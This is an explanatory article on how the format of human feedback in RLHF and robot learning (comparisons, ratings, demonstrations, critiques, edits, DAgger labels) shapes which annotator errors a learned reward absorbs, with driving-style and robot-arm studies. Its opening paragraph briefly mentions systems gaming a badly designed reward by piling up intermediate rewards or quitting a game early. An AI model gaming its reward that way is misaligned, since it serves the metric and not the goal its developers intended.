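# How the Format of Human Feedback Shapes Which Human Errors AI Models Learn

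## The five feedback formats and what a learner assumes about each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's responses to their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, but for many useful tasks nobody knows how to write the rule that assigns the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars as examples. It also notes that under a badly designed rule, a system may pile up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to avoid losing points. RLHF grew out of this difficulty, and it replaces the hand-written rule with an estimate of the reward based on people's feedback.

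The policy is the system being trained. It maps situations to actions or, in a language model, prompts to answers. The reward model is a separate model that takes an output and predicts, as a number, how good a person would find it. People respond to the policy's outputs, developers fit the reward model to those responses, and further training shifts the policy towards outputs with higher predicted reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still gives this loop as the standard formulation, with people choosing between pairs of outputs. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the responses.

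A feedback format is the kind of response a person gives. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. In a comparison, the person says which of two or more outputs is better. A rating scores one output on a fixed scale, which can be as simple as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A critique describes in words what is good or wrong about an output, and an edit changes the output itself. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out that choosing between pairs is so common that many researchers use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences. They consider such choices a very limited way to give feedback. People who give feedback for training or evaluation are called annotators, and the mistakes they make depend a good deal on the format.

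### One pair of summaries in five formats

Take a news article about a town council that voted 7–4 to close its Eastside library branch in June. The closure will save £300,000 a year, and the twelve staff will move to the central library. A language model has written two summaries. The short one correctly gives the vote, the branch and the month. The long one adds the saving and the number of staff, but ends by falsely saying that all twelve will lose their jobs.

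In a comparison, the annotator sees both summaries and clicks on one. An annotator who puts accuracy first should choose the short summary. A typical mistake is to choose the long one because it includes more detail, without checking the line about jobs against the article. The record contains only the click, so nobody can later tell whether the annotator missed the error or saw it and thought the extra detail mattered more.

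In the rating format, an annotator sees one summary at a time and scores it from one to seven. A careful annotator might give the short summary a 5 and the long one a 2. An annotator who misses the false line might give the long one a 6. Another might catch everything and still score both summaries a point higher than a colleague would, because nothing on the screen defines a 5. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise object that feedback on single outputs lacks any grounding and leaves the person responsible for staying consistent.

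For a demonstration, the annotator ignores both summaries and writes a new one. They may make the mistakes any hurried writer makes, such as writing July instead of June or leaving out the saving. The summary is also limited by the annotator's writing skill, which matters less in a comparison because people can often recognise a better summary than they could write.

A critique of the long summary might read: "The staff are moving to the central library, not losing their jobs." This identifies the error and corrects it, but the annotator has to think to mention it. An annotator who writes only that the summary is "a bit wordy" is correct but leaves out the serious error.

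To edit the long summary, the annotator replaces its last sentence and sends it back. The annotator usually leaves other flaws in place, such as clumsy phrasing, an odd order of facts, or a length that nobody starting from a blank page would have chosen. Psychologists call this effect of a starting value or draft on later judgment "anchoring."

People can give robots physical feedback in the same formats. They can demonstrate a task by steering the robot's arm through it, or make an edit, which roboticists call a correction, by pushing the arm off its path.

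### Reward-rational choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating a click, a sentence and a shove as the same kind of event. In each case, the person picks from a set of options, called the choice set, and tends to pick options with a high reward. The clearest illustration in the paper is the off switch. Somebody who turns a robot off could have done nothing, so the act is in effect a comparison between the robot stopping where it stands and the robot carrying on. Carrying on presumably had the lower reward.

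In symbols, the probability that the person picks option $c$ from choice set $C$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here $r$ is the reward that the person has in mind. The grounding function $\psi$ translates an option into robot behaviour, or into an output for a language model, because only behaviour has a reward. For example, the sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward until somebody works out which routes it permits. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the short summary is worth one unit of reward more than the long one. With $\beta = 0$, the annotator chooses at random and picks the short summary half the time. This rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 95% with $\beta = 3$. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, the person never errs, and each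 choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other.

The algorithm learns by using the formula in reverse to infer the reward from the choice. It assigns more probability to rewards that would have made the choice likely and less to the rest. Several formats can be combined into one estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the responses, as long as the responses are independent given the reward. Each format can have its own $\beta$.

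All this depends on knowing the choice set, which *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) defines as what the person could have done. In a comparison the options are on the screen, but in a demonstration the learner has to assume what they were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse, as can a wrong $\beta$. The table gives the choice sets that Jeon and colleagues define. They define none for numerical scales, so that row comes from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), which extends their scheme.

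| Format | Choice set | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Comparison | The two outputs on display | The chosen output |
| Rating, two-point | Reward or punish | Reward: the output as it was. Punish: the output the person had expected instead |
| Rating, numerical | The output paired with any score on the scale | The same output, whatever the score |
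| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All behaviours that obey the instruction, each equally likely |
| Edit, as a physical correction | Every displacement the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Edit, as an improved version | The original and the improved version | The chosen version |

Numerical ratings fit the scheme badly. If a 2 and a 6 both stand for the same summary, the formula gives them the same probability whatever the reward, so a rating would carry no information. Metz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the score as a direct reading of the reward, which is a different and stronger assumption about people.

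Critiques fit the scheme even less well. The language row covers instructions such as "Avoid the rug", which divide behaviours into those that comply and those that do not. A critique such as "The staff are not losing their jobs" identifies a fault in one output, but leaves unclear how much the fault matters and what the annotator thought of everything else. The choice set is also unclear, because it would have to contain every remark the annotator might have made. With instructions, what a speaker chose not to say can be useful evidence. For example, a robot told not to go into the water should not just stand still, since somebody who wanted that would have said so. With a critique, silence about the rest of the summary might mean that the annotator approved of it or stopped reading. Metz and colleagues replaced free text with scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and even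 then found the format "more undetermined than the other types". Jeon and colleagues had said from the start that their scheme would not cover everything.

The choice set also affects how much a single response can teach. One demonstration narrows the possible rewards more than one comparison does, because the demonstrated behaviour has to beat every alternative and not just one. For a complete body of feedback, however, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. This is because a comparison can involve any two behaviours, while a demonstration or correction only covers behaviours with the same starting point. Both results treat each response as an error-free constraint, so they describe how much a perfect annotator could convey but not how many mistakes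 a real one would make.

### Two losses and a wrong label

Most reward models are neural networks, and developers fit them by minimising a loss, a number for how far the predictions lie from the human responses. Metz and colleagues handled six kinds of feedback with only two losses. For a rating $v$ and a predicted reward $\hat r$, the loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = (v - \hat r)^2$$

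For a comparison it comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability of a preference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\hat r_B - \hat r_A)}, \qquad L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

This is reward-rational choice with two options and $\beta$ set to 1.

The two losses respond differently to a mistake. Suppose ten annotators rate the long summary, nine correctly give it a 2, and the tenth mistakenly gives it a 6. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the best prediction is 2.4. The mistake raises the reward by only 0.4, and it would raise it less among a hundred ratings. But the loss grows with the square of the error, so missing by four points adds sixteen times as much loss as missing by one.

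Now suppose the ten annotators compare the summaries, and one clicks on the long one by mistake. That click pushes the long summary's reward up and the short one's down. The push is strongest when the model gave the opposite order a high probability, but its size is bounded. With nine clicks in ten for the short summary, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units in its favour. The wrong click narrows the gap without reversing the order.

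A comparison depends only on the difference between two outputs' scores, so an annotator's general leniency cancels out. Leniency does affect a model fit to scores with squared error, because an annotator who adds a point to every score raises the predicted reward of the outputs they scored.

Demonstrations and edits can use the comparison loss too. Metz and colleagues paired each demonstration with random behaviour and each correction with the original, and trained the reward model to prefer the expert's behaviour. If an editor leaves a flaw alone, it appears in both versions, so the pair carries almost no information about it. Language-model developers more often train the policy to imitate demonstrations directly, so the policy also learns to reproduce flaws in the text.

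### Bias and noise

The wrong clicks so far were accidents. Such errors are noise, and they average out as responses accumulate. Bias doesn't average out, because it consistently pushes responses in the same direction. If six in ten annotators choose the long summary because long summaries look thorough, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4 units in favour of the summary with the false claim. A million more clicks from the same kind of annotator would only make that estimate more precise.

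The choice formula treats human errors as random noise, so it can't represent bias. For any positive $\beta$, the option with the highest reward is the most likely choice, so when most people choose the worse option, the algorithm infers that it was better. Lowering $\beta$ means the algorithm treats each response as less reliable, but it doesn't change which option the responses favor.

Some errors belong to neither heading, because the person made no mistake. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Someone who expected an excellent answer may honestly give a decent one a thumbs-down. If the training method treats that as a low absolute score, the error comes from the method. Using the reward model can add more errors. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers fit it to tell outputs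 apart and then use it to train a policy, and a model that is good at the first task may be poor at the second.

Much of the evidence on how error affects each format covers only noise, because it comes from simulated annotators. According to Metz and colleagues, the 2017 work that founded modern RLHF modelled human error by flipping 10% of the labels. Their own experiments added random disturbances to otherwise perfect feedback on ten simulated tasks, mostly in locomotion and driving. On two of the walking and running tasks, noise damaged the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons more than those learned from their descriptive format. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward less well before noise was added, but changed little afterwards. How closely a learned reward matched the true one also did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. On one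 task the policy did nearly as well as the expert despite a poorly matching reward, and on another it did badly despite a closely matching one. An error in the reward model therefore does not prove that the trained system has an error. Metz and colleagues did not include human biases, and called for studies with real people to measure them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in two existing sets of human judgments of language-model outputs by identifying annotators whose answers were inconsistent with each other. Dropping those annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were noise, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. Some of the shift may have occurred because the inconsistent annotators also held different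 views from the rest, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that careless answers cancel out.

### Procedure invariance

Using any feedback format relies on an assumption that decision theorists call procedure invariance, which is that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should reveal the same preference. If this assumption holds, a developer can choose between ratings and comparisons based on cost and mix them freely, but psychologists have known for decades that it often fails.

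In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) tested this hypothesis by asking 116 students at two Chicago universities to imagine that they were studying music and had between $10 and $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, but all answered the same question, on the same dollar scale, about how much they would pay. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary with the torn cover (p < .001), while among those who saw only one, the like-new dictionary drew higher offers. This second difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = .1), but the reversal between the two conditions was (p < .001).

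Hsee explained that a torn cover is easy to judge alone, but a number of entries is not. Few students knew whether 10,000 was many or few until they saw 20,000 next to it. He tested this with two CD players. One had better sound, expressed as an obscure distortion figure, and the other held more discs. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that, side by side, the player with better sound drew an average offer of $228, against $204 for the other. Seen separately, the players drew $212 and $256. When Hsee told students the usual range of distortion figures, the better-sounding player drew higher offers both ways. The wider effect has held up reasonably well. Altmetric lists a 2023 paper in *Collabra: Psychology* that reports a "mostly successful" close replication of related experiments by Hsee from 1998.

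Summaries plausibly work the same way. A missing fact is very hard to notice in a summary read alone but obvious beside another summary that includes it, while an awkward sentence is noticeable either way. Even careful annotators may therefore reward polish more when they rate summaries one at a time and coverage more when they compare them. As with the CD players, showing raters what the good and bad ends of the scale look like may partly correct this.

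People see more when they compare two options than when they rate one, but their comparisons aren't necessarily more reliable. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, considers the question open and doubts that the experiments can settle whether either way of judging is reliable. Separate ratings have some merit here, because a person who asks a chatbot for a summary usually gets only one. There may not even be a fixed preference for either format to measure, since Slovic argues in *The construction of preference* that people often build a preference while answering.

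Changing the wording of a question can affect what a model learns even when the feedback format stays the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered only the wording of the question people answered when comparing behaviours. The new wording moved people's preferences towards whichever mathematical model of preference the researchers had chosen in advance. It could also bring the learned reward closer to the intended one, though the size of the benefit depended on the task and the chosen model.

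## Drivers who preferred a more careful style than their own

A system that learns from demonstrations treats what a person did as what they want, and nobody has to word a question or define a scale. A self-driving car, for example, would record how its owner drives and copy it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want a car that drives as they do.

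### Fifteen drivers and four styles

The 15 participants were university students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24 and the others 30 or 31. In the first session, each drove a 9.6-mile simulated track of expressway and city streets, using a game steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers on parts of the same route. The car drove in four styles, in random order: the participant's own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had demonstrated.

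Participants did not know that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as a tight brake that had made them stop too early. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the other cars, reordered the road situations and smoothed some of the sideways wobble. After riding in all four styles, participants rated each on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The style with the highest preference rating counted as the preferred one, and if several styles tied for highest, all of them counted as preferred.

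Basu and colleagues used a defensiveness score to measure how careful each style was. The score combined measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, the distance from a junction at which braking began, and the speed through a turn. They put each measurement on a common scale across participants, reversed the speeds so that higher always meant more careful, and averaged the results for each task. A score of zero is roughly average for the participants.

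| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Average choice, compared with own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car ahead slows, forcing a lane change and return | −0.768 | −0.222 | More aggressive, not significant |
| 2. The same, with fast traffic in the next lane | −0.885 | 1.325 | More defensive, significant |
| 3. Stop at a light, then turn left on green | −1.82 | 0.766 | More defensive, significant |
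| 4. Turn right on green without stopping | −1.49 | 0.72 | No significant difference |

Across all four tasks, participants tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own (p = .012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated about 60 choices from only 15 people as independent.

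The options on offer also influenced the result. In task 1, even the "defensive" car was less careful than the average participant, so a careful driver who liked it best appears in the data as wanting a more aggressive car. In task 2, the defensive car was further from the average than the aggressive one, so choosing at random would have produced a slight lean towards caution. Task 3 is the best evidence for the finding because random choices would have leaned towards aggression, and people still chose the more careful styles.

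Participants mostly believed that they were choosing their own style. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they had rated as most like their own driving, and the defensiveness of the preferred style and the supposed own style correlated at 0.86. The correlation between the style people thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40, and 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car had left more room than they would have. Both ratings came from the same interview, and people may have decided that a ride they enjoyed must be how they drive, so the 0.86 correlation does not show that people look for a style that matches their self-image.

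### What a learner would infer from the drives

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour, on the assumption that people behave in ways that earn them a high reward. Basu and colleagues did not train a learner on their recordings, but the standard mathematics shows what one would conclude. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, give a common version. It describes each drive $\xi$ by a list of measured features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as speed and distance to other cars, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The learner has to find the weights $w$. If it starts out considering all weights equally plausible, then after $n$ demonstrations

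$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

where $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations.

Suppose a driver always leaves a one-second gap when changing lanes but would prefer two seconds as a passenger. For simplicity, assume these are the only possible gaps and the learner considers only two rewards. The "brisk" reward values the short gap one unit above the long gap, and the "careful" reward does the opposite. With $\beta_D = 1$, a one-second gap has a probability of 73% under the brisk reward and 27% under the careful one. After one lane change, the odds favour the brisk reward by 2.7 to 1. After ten, they are about 22,000 to 1, and a car that maximises the inferred reward will leave one second every time.

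With $\beta_D = 0.2$, ten lane changes give odds of only 7 to 1, but 50 raise them back to 22,000 to 1. The error is a bias, so more recordings of the same driver don't correct it.

### A mistake, or a different seat

The driver in this example may have done nothing wrong. A passenger can't brake and doesn't know what the car is about to do, so it is reasonable to want a larger gap as a passenger. Basu and colleagues expected a difference for this reason, and cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when not in control. On this reading, the demonstration accurately records what the person wants as a driver, and the error comes from the method's assumption that they want the same as a passenger.

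Drivers' confusion about which style was their own suggests another explanation. If people think they leave more room than they do, their driving falls short of their own standard, and a demonstration records a habit they would not endorse. That would be a human error specific to demonstrations. The study can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove on a German motorway, first as they usually did and then, on the way back, as they would like an automated car to drive them. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their usual driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations of the desired style averaged 0.36, a difference that was not significant (p = .272). They then rode the same route in a car that averaged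 0.18, and 26 of the 42 named its style as one they would prefer, either as their only choice or as one of several.

Better instructions therefore do not seem to be enough. When asked to show how they wanted the car to drive, many people drove roughly as they always did, then approved of a more careful style once they had experienced it. But the same study gives some support to copying the driver's own style. Participants whose style was close to the car's found the ride more comfortable than those who drove more aggressively (2.26 against 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3), although the difference in style was unrelated to how safe they felt.

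### Later tests of the same question

Basu and colleagues measured preferences with ratings, which have their own problems, and used a simulator that gave no sense of motion. They also acknowledge that they learned only which of a few options people liked best. Later studies have removed some of these limits.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, secretly recorded how people steered along a rural road in a simulator on a moving platform. The 32 participants who finished the study gave a passive style an average satisfaction score of 8.34 out of 10, compared with 6.96 for a replay of their own steering (p < .001). Only 18% clearly recognised the replay. A car that kept to the centre of the lane scored 7.94, which suggests caution was only part of the appeal. A replay reproduces every small steering correction,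 and participants may have disliked those more than the style itself.

*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) draws its evidence from the settings people chose, without relying on ratings. Fourteen people first drove a simulated highway themselves, then used a screen to adjust an automated car as it drove. The automated drives were slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps to the car ahead. They were also better centred in the lane, but lane centring was not one of the settings, so the controller must account for part of the difference.

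The preference for caution may depend on who is riding. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) asked 103 people online how fast they would drive in various written scenarios and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average, they wanted the car to go slightly slower. Those who trusted automated cars least wanted a lower speed than their own, while those who trusted them most wanted nearly the same speed, so the gap may shrink if trust grows with use. Delmas and colleagues also describe a study in which older participants preferred a car that drove faster than they did. Nobody in Basu's sample was over 31, so its results may not hold for older drivers.

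Several other studies have found that people prefer their own driving style, and Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, still describe the research as inconclusive. Engineers continue to build on the assumption that people want their own style. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, present a driving system trained by imitation and assume that users will expect its style to closely resemble their own habits. Many passengers prefer a more careful style, so the evidence is good enough to reject that assumption as a default, but it is too mixed to justify making every car more careful than its owner by a fixed amount.

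### Starting with a demonstration and refining with comparisons

Demonstrations still contain a lot of information, and roboticists have looked for ways to use them without relying on them alone. Palan and colleagues developed DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a rough estimate of the reward and then refines that estimate by asking the person to compare pairs of robot movements. They argue that the comparisons should be closer to what people want, because people are judging the robot's behaviour rather than producing their own.

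Palan and colleagues tested this with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to get as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant trained the arm with five demonstrations and IRL, and separately with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons (DemPref). The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would learn a simulated user's reward about equally well. The robot then performed the task in rearranged surroundings. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did better, and said they would rather use that system again (p = .02 for both). They did not find it easier to use, partly because each new comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

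The robots trained with IRL often failed to reach for the target. They had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and when the block was closer than in training, the penalty for passing it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. The participants had not shown that they wanted this, but their demonstrations all came from one layout, which left the right balance between the two goals uncertain, and many participants had trouble steering the arm. Comparisons reduced this problem, although Palan and colleagues expected that more varied training layouts and better features would also have helped.

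*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extends this work and reports how many comparisons a demonstration saves. One demonstration and ten comparisons made the learner as accurate as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a spacecraft-landing task and 20 on the robot-arm task. But on the arm task, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, because the demonstrations were poor and made the learner more confident in a reward that was further from the true one.

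These figures come from simulated users whose demonstrations and comparisons followed the same reward, so the experiments never included a driver who drives one way but prefers another. Bıyık and colleagues cite Basu's result as a reason to use more than demonstrations, but neither robot study measured whether comparisons correct that bias.

The mathematics suggests that comparisons could correct the bias, depending on how much weight the learner gives each format. In the lane-changing example, ten demonstrations with $\beta_D = 1$ gave odds of 22,000 to 1 for the brisk reward. If the passenger then compares one-second and two-second gaps, and chooses the two-second gap they prefer 73% of the time, it takes about 22 comparisons on average to bring the odds back to even. Bıyık and colleagues usually set $\beta_D$ to 0.02, against 1 for comparisons. The same ten demonstrations then give odds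 of only 1.2 to 1, and a single comparison in favour of the longer gap reverses them. The demonstrations are still biased when $\beta_D$ is low, but better evidence can outweigh them more easily.

Comparisons help only if people can answer them. A question meant to halve a range of possible speeds might be whether somebody would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but few passengers could tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions that would be informative and that the person would be fairly sure how to answer. In tests with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on the robot arm, participants found these questions easier than those from an older method (p < .005). The simulation group also preferred the resulting behaviour (p < .05).

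Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to cars in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*. They used recordings of human driving to decide which styles to show a passenger for comparison. In simulation, the method found a suitable style faster and showed fewer unsuitable ones. A real passenger who wants the car to drive more carefully than the recordings suggest would be a harder test.

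Schwager and colleagues, who work mostly at Porsche, collected feedback while people were using the automated system. Their speed controller started from its normal settings and changed them when a driver pressed a pedal or adjusted the set speed. Because people tend to react late and then overreact, the controller averaged the driver's speed with its own instead of copying the pedal presses exactly. Among 43 people in a simulator, satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and the share of driving time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the learning version second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The controller also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found it irritating to undo the resulting changes.

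## Controlling a robot compared with correcting it afterwards

A demonstration covers only the situations the person got into. Recordings of a good driver contain few skids, so a policy that copies them learns little about handling one. A small copying error can put a robot in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another error and drift further from its training data. More recordings of good driving don't help much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), in which a person corrects the robot's own attempts.

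### How DAgger works

Suppose a policy copies the expert wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, in the situations that the expert usually meets. If errors had no effect on later steps, a task of $T$ steps would produce $T\epsilon$ errors on average. In the worst case, a single error puts the robot in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, and every later action may be wrong. An error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and affect up to $T$ steps, so the bound on expected errors is $T^2\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the worst-case bound is 10 errors, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps.

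DAgger tackles the problem by collecting the expert's advice in the situations that the robot gets itself into:

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy to imitate the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task with this policy, mistakes included.
3. For each situation the robot reached, the person gives the action they would have taken there. This action is the label.
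4. The developer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 several times and keeps the policy that performs best.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with a suitable learner and enough rounds, the cost of the resulting policy exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon_N$, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy across the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If experts can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to $T$.

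"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. With imitation alone, extra laps from the human expert brought no improvement because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of each action. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations included no examples of getting free, and the policy trained by imitation alone often got stuck. The proof for DAgger measures errors against the expert's labels, so it doesn't cover cases where a person's labels differ from what they would have done when in control.

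### Ten people and a cluster of blocks

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested DAgger with ordinary human labellers in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. Ten Berkeley students, who knew some robotics but not the learning methods, taught a robot arm to push one block away from a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend or retract. An attempt succeeded if one block's centre ended up at least 10 cm from the centres of all the others.

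Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and separately labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts. The order of these two tasks varied between students. To label an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved at each moment. An on-screen overlay showed the size of the movement they indicated. The robot learned a new policy after the first 20 labelled attempts, as DAgger requires.

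The researchers tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the blocks. After 60 trajectories, policies trained only on steering succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on later labels succeeded about 40%. The difference was statistically significant, although this was a pilot study with one task and ten people.

Laskey and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that the half-trained robot reached places where the right action was complicated, such as backing up or changing direction sharply, and so harder to learn. In support, they found that the policies trained on labels were worse at predicting the person's actions in held-out attempts. For extending the arm, the average error was 3.4 mm, against 2.1 mm for the other policies. They call this difference significant, but the standard errors of 1.0 and 0.2 mm are too large to establish that without a paired test.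 Inconsistent labels would also have made the actions harder to predict.

The other explanation is that people are bad at labelling. Five participants each steered the arm through five more demonstrations, then tried to reproduce their own actions in the labelling interface. The correlation between the original and reproduced actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. The participants were labelling their own paths, so the mismatch can't be due to the odd situations that a badly trained robot gets into. Some of it may come from switching from a controller to a mouse, and a correlation doesn't show whether the labels differed from the original actions in a consistent direction.

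The mismatch probably arises because labellers never see the effect of the action they suggest. Someone who steers an arm too far sees it happen and steers back, so the recording contains the correction as well as the error. Someone labelling a video has to imagine where their action would have taken the arm, because the next frame shows the result of the robot's action. They could therefore keep suggesting turns that are too sharp without seeing the error.

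### Simulations with perfect labels

Laskey and colleagues also ran simulations with a computer as the supervisor, which removed human error from the comparison between the two methods. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, a robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares, and 16% of its moves went astray. When the policy was a simple linear model that could not fully represent the supervisor's behaviour, labelling did better than demonstrations. When the policy was a deep decision tree, which could represent that behaviour, the two methods learned equally fast and both matched the supervisor.

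The two methods still performed equally well when the researchers replaced 30% of the labels with random ones. Both needed more data, but the noise averaged out.

Labelling the robot's actions afterwards worked less well than demonstrating the task in a simulation where the robot's mistakes took it into a region it didn't need to enter. The robot behaved as if it were four times heavier there, so the supervisor used a different rule to steer it. Demonstrations stayed in the ordinary region, so a single linear policy could fit them. DAgger, the labelling method, had to fit one linear policy to both rules and never matched the supervisor.

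Laskey and colleagues then proved that in some environments DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Their counterexample has three successive forks and only two possible policies, "always left" and "always right". At the first fork the supervisor chooses left, but a robot that tries to go left slips to the right a quarter of the time. At the next two forks, the supervisor chooses left on the left-hand side and right on the right-hand side. "Always left" is the better policy, because its choices differ from the supervisor's 0.5 times per run on average, compared with once for "always right".

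The learner picks whichever direction appears more often in its data. With demonstrations alone, three-quarters of the runs are left-left-left and the rest are left-right-right, so the learner settles on "always left" as the data accumulate. DAgger starts with a few demonstrations, and if slips happen to make up more than three-quarters of them, its first policy is "always right", because each slip adds two "rights" and one "left" while a normal run adds three "lefts". Every attempt then goes right, the supervisor correctly labels it left-right-right, and "right" permanently keeps its majority.

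The chance of this is one in four with one initial demonstration, but less than one in a million with the 20 used in the robot experiment. A policy that could choose differently at each fork would also avoid the trap. The proof therefore does little to explain why the students' robots did badly, and the labelling test is better evidence on that question.

### Labelling errors that differ from person to person

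*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) proposed that each person's labelling errors follow a pattern. Some people turn the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some react late while others anticipate. More labels would correct random errors like those in the grid worlds, but not these biases within one person's data. Across a group, the biases may partly cancel.

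Their system, MIND MELD, learns each person's pattern and adjusts the labels to compensate. People first label a set of pre-recorded drives for which a path-planning program has worked out the best steering. A neural network then learns to predict the gap between a person's label and the program's answer:

$$\text{adjusted label}_t = a_t + \hat d_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's label at time $t$, and $\hat d_t$ is the predicted gap. The network predicts this gap from the labels just before and after time $t$ and from a short list of numbers that summarises the person's style.

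For its main study, *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) trained the network on labels from 76 people and tested it with 42 others. Each of the 42 taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles, using MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and plain demonstrations in random order. The network's adjustments improved the new participants' labels by 37.6%. Cars trained with MIND MELD reached the ball 2.1 times as often as those trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as those trained on demonstrations (p < .001 for both). The advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who reacted late (r = .36, p = .017), as one would expect if cars trained with DAgger were learning those delays.

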